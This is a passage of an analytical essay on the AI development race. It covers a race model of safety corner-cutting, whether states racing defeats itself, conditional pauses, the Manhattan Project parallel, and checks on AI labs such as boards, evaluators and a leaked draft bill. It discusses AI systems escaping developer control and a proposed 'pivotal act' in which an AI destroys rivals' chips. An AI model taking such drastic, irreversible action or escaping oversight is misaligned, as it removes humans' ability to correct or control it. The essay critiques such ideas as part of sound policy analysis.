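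A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. The runner-up can still win by cutting its safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, and it can then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners is therefore worthwhile whenever

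*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ / *e*

The leader can see this too, so it limits its own safety to Δ / *e*, or to 1 if its lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 40% if the enmity is 0.5 and 20% if the enmity is 1. The enmity here is the runner-up's, so if OpenAI is ahead and Anthropic dreads an OpenAI victory, OpenAI has to be less careful to stay ahead.

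The overall risk of disaster is the average risk over all possible capabilities. The formulas are simplest when *μ* = 1, which means the most a team can gain from skill equals the most it can gain by dropping every precaution.

- If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the risk is 1 − 1/(*ne*), or zero if that is negative.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − *n* / [(*n* + 1)(*ne* − *e* + 1)].
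- If every team knows every capability, the risk is 1 − [1 − (1 − *e*)^(*n*+1)] / [(*n* + 1)*e*].

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

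More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in these cases so do more teams. A larger *μ*, which makes skill count for more compared with cutting corners, makes it less likely. Surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely. Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, are always the safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead can't tell whether a cut in safety would win the race. A team that knows it is just behind can tell exactly how much safety it would have to cut to win. In the table, teams that know about their rivals as well as themselves face the same risk as teams that know only about themselves, or a lower one. If skill counts for more, knowing about rivals can raise the risk, from 19% to 23% for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 2.

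In the model, the effect of one lab stopping depends on its place in the race. With three labs that have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capabilities, the risk is 53%. If the lab in third place stops, nothing changes, because the leader was only worried about the runner-up. If the leader stops, the old runner-up leads and has to worry about the third lab. The gap between those two is on average the same as the gap between the first two was, so the risk is still 53%. But if the runner-up stops, the leader has a much larger lead, and the risk falls to about 19%. This is awkward for anyone who believes that "you can't do safety from second place", because in the model the runner-up is the only lab whose stopping lowers the risk.

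Developers can fairly object that the model assumes every team is equally careful by nature and cuts corners only under pressure. The worse-actor argument assumes instead that some developers would be reckless even with no rival close behind. If the leader is one of them, the runner-up's withdrawal gives it more time, but it won't spend that time on safety. The model also excludes promises, since the teams choose once and never communicate.

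It does show how exaggerating the worse-actor argument can do harm. A lab that overestimates how bad a rival's victory would be raises its own *e*. If *e* rises from 0.5 to 1 for two labs that know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 42% to 67%, although neither lab has become more reckless by temperament.

### Why a race between states may defeat itself

Companies race within countries, but Amodei's current reason for not pausing concerns competition between countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put their own survival first.

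If both are true, a state that sees its rival about to win has reason to attack while it still can. A race also leaves little time to make the system controllable. And if the winner controls it, a few people in that country hold power that elections and courts weren't designed to restrain. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a race to raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of AI, and of undermining liberal democracy, which the American side would be racing to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites their paper and argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war.

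Katzke and Futerman also dispute the usual view that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that nobody raced and races only for fear that the other will. Invented payoffs show the difference.

| What happens | Our payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Our payoff in a trust dilemma |
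|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| We race and they hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| We hold back and they race | 1 | 1 |

Only the first two rows change, because winning the race now carries a serious chance of disaster for the winner. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always better by one point. In the trust dilemma, the better choice depends on the probability *q* that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is more than a half. A country in this position would do better to spend its effort on inspections and on showing what it is doing than on getting further ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

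Other models have much worse outcomes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is. If a player expects to share the same catastrophe whether it launches or its rival does, a larger catastrophe gives it no more reason to wait, and only the prize for being first affects its choice. The worse-actor argument has the same structure, because it depends on the belief that one's own restraint has no effect on anyone else's. The models reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about that effect.

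The trust dilemma also requires both governments to believe in the danger. A government that thinks AI is safe to build faces the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and its rival has to plan for that. The public evidence from 2026 isn't encouraging. By Alberto's account, Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". But that month the two governments also agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. People also say that China would refuse a mutual pause, though nobody has offered it one. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that both countries pause, and the opponent keeps objecting as if only one would.

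### Whether rivals follow

Rival companies have matched Anthropic on at least some things. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that when Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, Altman promised that OpenAI would allow them too. Altman added that people at OpenAI had been discussing how to pace development for weeks, so he may already have been leaning that way. Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the call. But Mowshowitz says the labs haven't given the evaluators all the access they promised, in order to protect their trade secrets.

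Amodei describes a quieter way in which rivals copy Anthropic. When someone joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care. Those companies would still have become more interested in the practice, but this is Amodei's own account, and he names no example.

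OpenAI has also made the first move. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much better they must get at monitoring their models before crossing each new threshold. OpenAI prefers to measure progress by perplexity, which it calculates from the loss data it published. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between five equally likely ones. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

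These figures would be a difficult basis for an agreement. Pachocki admits that they are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. In the race model, learning how strong rivals are can make teams more or less careful, depending on how much skill matters. But the model's teams can't make agreements. Labs that want to slow down together need to know how far along the others are, so the same figures might worsen a race or make an agreement possible. OpenAI is betting that others will respond with an offer.

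So far, the labs have matched each other only on steps that required little sacrifice. Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. OpenAI paused in September after its own accidents, and its 30 November statement announced no delay to match Anthropic's six-week one. The lack of a matching delay is weaker evidence than it seems about whether OpenAI would match a step that required a large sacrifice, because Anthropic didn't make its delay conditional on how other labs responded.

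### Stopping with a date attached

Geoffrey Irving's conditional pause would test whether a worse developer would win if a careful one stopped. Under this plan, a company pauses, then resumes if its rivals haven't followed by a stated date. This gives it a third option besides continuing to race and stopping permanently. The consequences of each option depend on what the rivals are like.

| Choice | If rivals would follow | If rivals would not follow |
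|---|---|---|
| Race on | The race continues although it could have slowed | The careful lab keeps its place |
| Stop for good | Everyone slows down | The careful lab loses its place |
| Pause until a stated date | Everyone slows down | The careful lab loses some ground, then resumes |

Racing on is the best choice only if rivals wouldn't join a pause, and a lab that races on never learns whether they would have. A conditional pause has a downside if they don't join, but it lets the lab observe what rivals do instead of guessing their intentions. This matters a good deal if the corrupted-hardware argument is right, because self-interest would lead a lab to misjudge those intentions. The lab can ask OpenAI to pause too and wait to see whether it does, without relying on its own opinion of the company.

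Lifland recommends something similar for countries. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as it could without losing.

The main objection to pausing is that trailing labs would catch up. According to Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Anthropic wrote in its June report that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and that this gives everyone an enormous incentive to cheat. If the nearest rival is one month behind and doesn't stop, a lab that pauses for three months would end up two months behind. By then it may have lost customers and the attention of officials. It would also have used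 up its lead early, when AI systems are less dangerous and less able to help with alignment research, and it couldn't use the same lead again later.

How much this matters depends on how much risk a failed pause would add. Trying the pause lowers the expected risk if the chance that rivals join is greater than *x* / (*g* + *x*), where *g* is the reduction in risk if they join and *x* is the added risk if they don't. In the earlier invented example, *g* was nine percentage points and *x* was half a point, so the chance had to be greater than about 5%. A lab that thought a failed pause would add five points would need a chance of about 36%, so the two sides could agree about how likely OpenAI is to follow and still disagree about whether to try.

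*x* may be small. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, there is very little lead to protect. If the lead is longer, Anthropic can give up some of it. How much it loses also depends on which work stops. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining puts off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland suspects that this is a slight underestimate. If the estimate is roughly right, a lab can postpone its biggest training run for weeks and hardly fall behind.

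But a pause that sets a lab back two days requires little of anyone who joins it, and it gains only two days. The 60- to 90-day waiting periods that Amodei wants Congress to impose on new models would do more. Lifland's group calculates that, if they applied to every improvement from January 2027, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own fourteen-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain. A useful conditional pause would have to set a lab back more than the six-week delay did, and the lab could lengthen it in stages as others joined.

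A pause that depends on other developers joining would need careful terms. If every AI developer has to join, the least careful one can block it. If only OpenAI has to join, a third company may catch up with both it and Anthropic. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, complains that Anthropic's June report admitted that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but specified none of them. Without those terms, Anthropic's leaders could also decide afterwards that the conditions for pausing hadn't been met.

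Nuclear testing offers a precedent for each side. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. France, which hadn't joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a long series of tests that included the largest explosion ever made. The Soviet tests support the fear that rivals will use a pause to prepare. In June 1963, however, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere unless other states did, and within two months the three countries signed a treaty banning such tests. Other governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, whereas Anthropic's report says that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". That difference would make cheating a bigger worry with AI, at least between countries. Companies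 in one city would find it harder to hide a large training run, because their staff know each other and often change employers.

### The German bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of scientists building something terrible because they feared a worse actor would. In 1939, physicists who had fled Europe, including Albert Einstein, warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, shared their fear. He thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using such a weapon, and in early 1944 he joined the American project at Los Alamos.

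The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable, but Germany had no serious bomb project for most of the time the Manhattan Project was running. In 1942, the year that project got properly under way, German officials concluded that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research effort going. The Manhattan Project's leaders didn't learn this until late 1944, when American investigators following the Allied armies found the Germans' papers.

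When Rotblat heard that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and he left by the end of 1944. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and work at Los Alamos continued at full speed until the first test in July. In an account published forty years later, Rotblat said that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, and that others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. He also recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

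When Hitler's defeat removed the original reason for building the bomb, there were others to replace it. Some were serious, since the war with Japan was killing people every day and the Soviet Union did build a bomb in 1949. A scientist could have stayed whether or not he was deceiving himself. But someone who had joined only because of Hitler, and still wanted to finish the bomb afterwards, had learned something about his motives. A developer who says he is racing because of his rivals can test his own motives in advance by writing down what he would do if OpenAI and China stopped. Amodei has said that he opposes a pause for other reasons too, so he might answer that he would carry on more slowly.

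The parallel with the Manhattan Project fails in several ways. Germany wasn't close to building a bomb, while OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other repeatedly, and Chinese models are months behind and on sale to anyone. Anthropic can see how close its rivals are without waiting for an army to capture their papers. No single government created the AI companies, and if one lab stopped, its competitors could hire its staff, whereas the United States had no second bomb project ready to take over from Los Alamos. The physicists had also calculated, to their own satisfaction, that the first explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

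Hahn points to another difference. Arms control limited weapons without trying to stop research in physics, and its inspections and treaties took decades to build and still have gaps. AI developers can't rely on the same division between research and weapons, because the dangerous step may be training a system or using it inside the company, long before anyone deploys it.

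## Claims to control advanced AI, and who can check the holder

Winning the AI race, or ending it by force, would give someone a great deal of power. The revolutionary in Yudkowsky's argument sincerely seeks power for the good of his tribe, so the corrupted-hardware argument applies more directly to a claim to control AI than to a decision to train a larger model. OpenAI's founders questioned one another's claims to control in 2017, in emails that Musk's lawsuit against the company later made public.

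### The founders' emails

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they doubted that a charity could raise it. They began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control. He expected that control to shrink as the board grew, until he appointed four of its sixteen directors. He said he would not be comfortable with less than a quarter of the votes.

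On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, and Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They wrote that he had said he didn't want that control, but had shown during the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. Musk feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

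They also didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and wrote that his "stated reasons have changed". They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions, and had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. They had also avoided thinking seriously about what success would mean, because it seemed "so hubristic".

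The email is a rare first-hand account of motivated reasoning. Sutskever and Brockman noticed a convenient gap in their own thinking and identified money as the cause, years before a lawsuit gave anyone a reason to say so. However, they noticed it only as they were about to make their final commitment, and they too stood to lose influence if Musk took control. The email is also not evidence that Musk or Altman would have abused the position. It shows that two close colleagues who wanted to work with both men could not tell whether they would.

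Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. He left the board in February 2018. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this while fighting his lawsuit, so it is one party's version. OpenAI also published more of Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that converting the nonprofit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk in 2019. It says Brockman had been worried about accepting Musk's terms and then going behind his back, and that Musk had since left and encouraged the others to raise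 billions in their own way.

### What the court decided

Musk asked the court to remove Altman, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and award $150 billion in damages. At the three-week trial in Oakland, several witnesses, including the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed those claims.

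Under the verdict form, jurors who found that a claim was filed too late were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken its trust, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). So no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission. Musk promised to appeal, but by the autumn the judge had not entered the separate judgment required for an appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still going forward, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything.

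The case was a poor check on whoever controls AI. It reached trial more than eight years after the events in the emails, and the plaintiff ran a competing AI company. Each side accused the other of presenting self-interest as concern for humanity, and the court never had to decide whether either was right.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei has made a broader claim, on behalf of countries instead of himself. In "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay about the good AI could do, he proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting too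 than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped that a lead that might at first be temporary could become lasting. He called the optimistic result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

This is a better claim than Musk's in one respect, since democracies have elections, courts and newspapers to restrain whoever holds the advantage, and Amodei was not asking to hold it himself. In the same essay he said he disliked hearing AI company leaders talk as though their mission were to bring about the new world single-handed. But those restraints protect a coalition's own citizens. People in other countries would have no vote in how it used its superiority, and the strategy works by making their resistance hopeless. The advantage could also weaken the restraints at home, a risk Katzke and Futerman see in any race between states. Amodei takes this risk seriously. In *The Adolescence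 of Technology* he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he listed AI companies among those who might misuse such power.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, replied to the 2024 essay that month and called the entente strategy a delusion. He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that a race to build AGI nobody knows how to control is a suicide race, which both sides lose if either finishes. A coalition can't use a decisive advantage that it doesn't control. He proposed that America and China each forbid uncontrollable AGI at home, out of self-interest, and compete instead over what he called tool AI, controllable systems that serve particular purposes.

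Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about whether people will be able to control AGI by the time it arrives. If they can, Tegmark's ban gives up a great deal, and a government that secretly breaks it could gain the advantage Amodei fears. The coalition's good intentions won't matter if AGI can't be controlled. While this remains uncertain, Tegmark's proposal has the advantage that nobody has to be fit to hold decisive power if nobody holds it. But somebody would still have to enforce the bans, and that would give the enforcers power.

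### One act that settles the danger

The most extreme claim is that a careful lab should use its lead for a pivotal act, one that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky himself made the best-known case for this in 2022. He thought that if one group learned to build a controllable AI, less careful groups would soon build uncontrollable ones, so the first group would have to do something drastic before they did. His example was an AI that destroys every advanced AI chip in the world, which he meant as an indication of scale, not a plan. He has since campaigned for an international treaty to stop the technology.

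He isn't obviously contradicting himself, since he had allowed that the rule against taking power might have exceptions. But a pivotal act is a very bad candidate for an exception. A few people would decide, probably in secret, that the time had come and that they were the right people to act. They would be under extreme time pressure, because their lead might last only weeks. If they had misjudged their AI or themselves, nobody could reverse the result. Scott Alexander's Plan C is milder because it ends in an agreed pause among careful companies, though no agreement is possible if only one such company is left.

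Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that planning to disable everyone else's AI does harm long before anyone acts on the plan. It gives governments and rivals good reason to fear the lab, and they may hurry to build their own systems or try to stop the lab by force. He also doubted that the people who build the AI must be the ones to act, since they could show governments what it can do and let them respond. Defenders of a pivotal act answer that governments would be too slow. Events in 2026 give both sides some support. The US government stopped two of Anthropic's models within weeks of their release, but it used export controls, which were written for other purposes.

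### Power that somebody will hold

The defenders' best point is that a careful person who refuses power leaves it to someone else. If AI becomes as capable as Altman and Amodei expect, some company, government or general will control it, or the AI system will control itself. Yudkowsky's usurper could leave the tribe as it was, but the developers say they don't have that option.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration barred the company from Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic fought the decision in court. People who think the government was wrong have reason to be glad that somebody with scruples was able to refuse. But unelected executives were then deciding what an elected government could do with an important technology. Their supporters would like that less if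 an executive they distrusted had that power.

Someone will hold the power, then, but it doesn't follow that the present claimant should. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk can all use the argument with equal sincerity. The argument also doesn't settle how much power any one holder should have. A US president commands nuclear weapons but still faces elections, courts and a Congress that controls the budget. The developers' argument shows that nobody can rely on abstention, but there still needs to be someone who can block the holder's decisions.

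A checker can be useful without being wiser or less biased than the person it checks, as long as its biases are different. Suppose a lab's leaders wrongly approve half of the dangerous steps they consider. If a second checker must also approve each step, and it is wrong just as often but its errors are unrelated to theirs, only a quarter of the dangerous steps go ahead. If the checker simply adopts the lab's opinion half the time, 37.5% go ahead. If it always does, half go ahead, the same as with no checker. The downside is that a second veto also blocks some safe steps.

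### Four questions about a check

The table shows who appoints each body that might restrain a developer, what that body can see, whether it can stop anything, and who can override it. It covers arrangements the labs have had, promised or asked for. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. Embedded evaluators are the outside testers whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit.

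| Check | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a model? | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | Its own members | Largely what management told it | Yes, and it could dismiss the chief executive | Staff and investors, by threatening to leave |
| OpenAI Foundation, since 2025 | Its own members | Company reports and a safety committee's reviews | Yes, through that committee | In practice, directors who also sit on the company's board |
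| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | What Anthropic shares, with notice of some major decisions | Only by changing directors | A large supermajority of shareholders |
| Embedded evaluators | The lab that admits them | What the lab lets them see | No | The lab |
| White House accord | The companies | Internal controls | No | Any company that ignores it |
| Testing under the law Amodei wants | Government | Models before training, internal use and release | Yes | Courts, and the officials who run the agency |

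OpenAI's old board had the most complete formal powers. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which suggests it could see little of what the company was doing. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

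The employees may have been right. The directors explained themselves badly, and a law firm that reviewed the affair concluded that they had the authority to remove Altman but that his conduct had not required it. The employees also stood to make a lot of money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A board has much less power than its legal documents give it if it can dismiss a leader but can't survive the departure of everyone who would profit from his staying.

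OpenAI's 2025 restructuring kept a nonprofit in control, after months of tense negotiation with California's attorney general. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and owned a stake in it worth $130 billion at the time. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But when the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation overruled the company, its directors would largely be overruling themselves, and the Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the company it supervises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who hold no shares in the company, can still enforce the conditions they set.

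Altman had suggested another check in November 2015, before OpenAI's launch. According to OpenAI (2024), he told Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would have been the first three directors and would have elected two outsiders, so founders would have held a majority on the board meant to check them.

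Anthropic designed its Trust in 2023 to be more independent of financial interests. The trustees hold no shares in the company, choose their own successors and can elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. They can't order anyone to stop training a model, though directors they appoint could dismiss the chief executive. In case the experiment failed, Anthropic also let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees were in place when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but outsiders can't tell whether they agreed with the change or opposed it privately and lost.

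Embedded evaluators could see for themselves what happens inside the company, which neither board could do. They can't stop anything, but a lab would find it embarrassing to carry on after evaluators it had invited in raised an alarm in public. That depends on the lab letting them speak and see enough to judge, and Mowshowitz reports that the labs have held back some of the access they promised. A law could require part of what the labs promised. A proposal in Massachusetts would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported it in September 2026, while OpenAI and Google opposed it.

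The White House accord does the least to check the companies. Six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. But when a company publishes its controls, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, employees and journalists have a standard to hold it to.

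Only the legally required testing that Amodei asked for in November 2026 does well on all four questions. But it would give whoever is president the power to block a model, and Anthropic has a particular reason to worry about that.

### Anthropic's draft bill as a test

A company that took the corrupted-hardware argument seriously would want outsiders to be able to stop it, especially when it was sure they were wrong. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, showed how easy the company was then willing to make it for outsiders to do so.

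The draft let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger had to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The procedure, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes it, had several steps:

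1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department examine the labs and their models periodically. The labs can pay them, as long as the pay doesn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent danger of the listed kinds reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department can't stop the model itself, but can ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.
4. No other federal agency or official can halt the model's development, release or internal use.

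The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of incidents.

Nathan Calvin read the leaked Anthropic draft bill with what he called visceral anger. In comments in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he objected to the combination of two provisions. One seemed designed to prevent states from suspending a model even to protect their citizens from imminent catastrophe. The other would require the federal government to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the disaster. The judge would give the agency's view no special weight and would have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer, but would have no matching instruction to consider how going ahead would harm everyone else. Nate Soares concluded that the law would make it even harder for a court to block an AI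 that threatens all humanity.

Much depends on the word "imminent". Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a new system will escape control next year and kill a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths, but a judge might well find that the danger isn't imminent. A model certain to injure 60 people this week would easily qualify. People who warn of losing control mostly expect the danger to look like the 2% case until it is too late to act.

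Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. It keeps auditors on continuously and gives them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, does. But it leaves regulators almost no power to write detailed rules, and its emergency shutdown power is weaker. He thought it wild that the government wouldn't license the auditors, because labs would shop for the cheapest and least bothersome ones. Anthropic might trust itself to choose well, but it would be unlikely to trust OpenAI to do so.

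Anthropic's spokesperson told AFP that the draft lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. In a fuller reply, Anthony Cimino, of the company's federal affairs team, wrote that the threshold came straight from California law and was probably due for reconsideration. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said courts should guard it against abuse, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. On state law, he promised changes to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

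Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison worked against Anthropic. Under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without notifying the employer, and the two sides argue afterwards. He would like governments to deal with a dangerous model the same way. He added that under the draft, evaluators chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab.

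Anthropic's best defence, which Cimino only hinted at, is that a president could abuse the government's powers over AI companies. The Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, and the halt it imposed in June lasted more than two weeks. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI criticised the government's response as improvised and heavy-handed, and said it gave the affected company no due process. Bullock agreed that the two powers the draft weakened were the ones a president with a grudge could most easily abuse. The journalist Kelsey Piper was harsher about this fear, arguing that Anthropic admits it is doing something extremely dangerous but is terrified that the president could make it stop.

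Fear of the president explains much of the draft, including why a judge has to approve a suspension and why Commerce can't act alone. It doesn't explain why labs should pick their evaluators without any licensing, or why California should lose the power to suspend a model, since its governor has not punished Anthropic. Those provisions are easier to explain by commercial convenience, or by a wish to win over legislators who dislike regulation. A company can have good reasons to distrust one checker, but its distrust looks less like caution about abuse if it reduces the powers of all the others in the same document.

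The October draft was also weaker than Anthropic's position in June. Anthropic (2026) had published a framework that month calling for mandatory testing, external evaluators and accountability to government. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also said then that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored that state's AI safety law, pointed out that by this standard the draft should not have overridden any state law. Amodei moved to a stronger position in November, after critics complained. In his reply to Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". The critics responded to the draft within a day or two, but they could do so only because someone had given a reporter a copy of the bill.

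## How much a suspicion of bias should count against an argument

An Anthropic employee could accept everything the critics say about money, pride and like-minded colleagues, and still ask what it has to do with whether Anthropic should stay at the frontier. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. Whether a careless developer is about to build superintelligence doesn't depend on what Dario Amodei's shares are worth.

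The employee is right about any argument that other people can check. A mathematician may want her proof to work because she wants a prize, but once readers have checked it line by line, her wishes don't matter. Parts of the labs' case can be checked too. Outside researchers measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, so a critic who answers those measurements by pointing to Amodei's wealth has committed the fallacy.

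Other parts depend on judgements that outsiders can't repeat, such as whether a lab would really stop in time, or what its rivals intend. On these questions the lab is more like a witness. A jury can't go back and see whether the light was red, so it reasonably considers whether the witness had been drinking and whether he is the defendant's brother when deciding how far to trust him.

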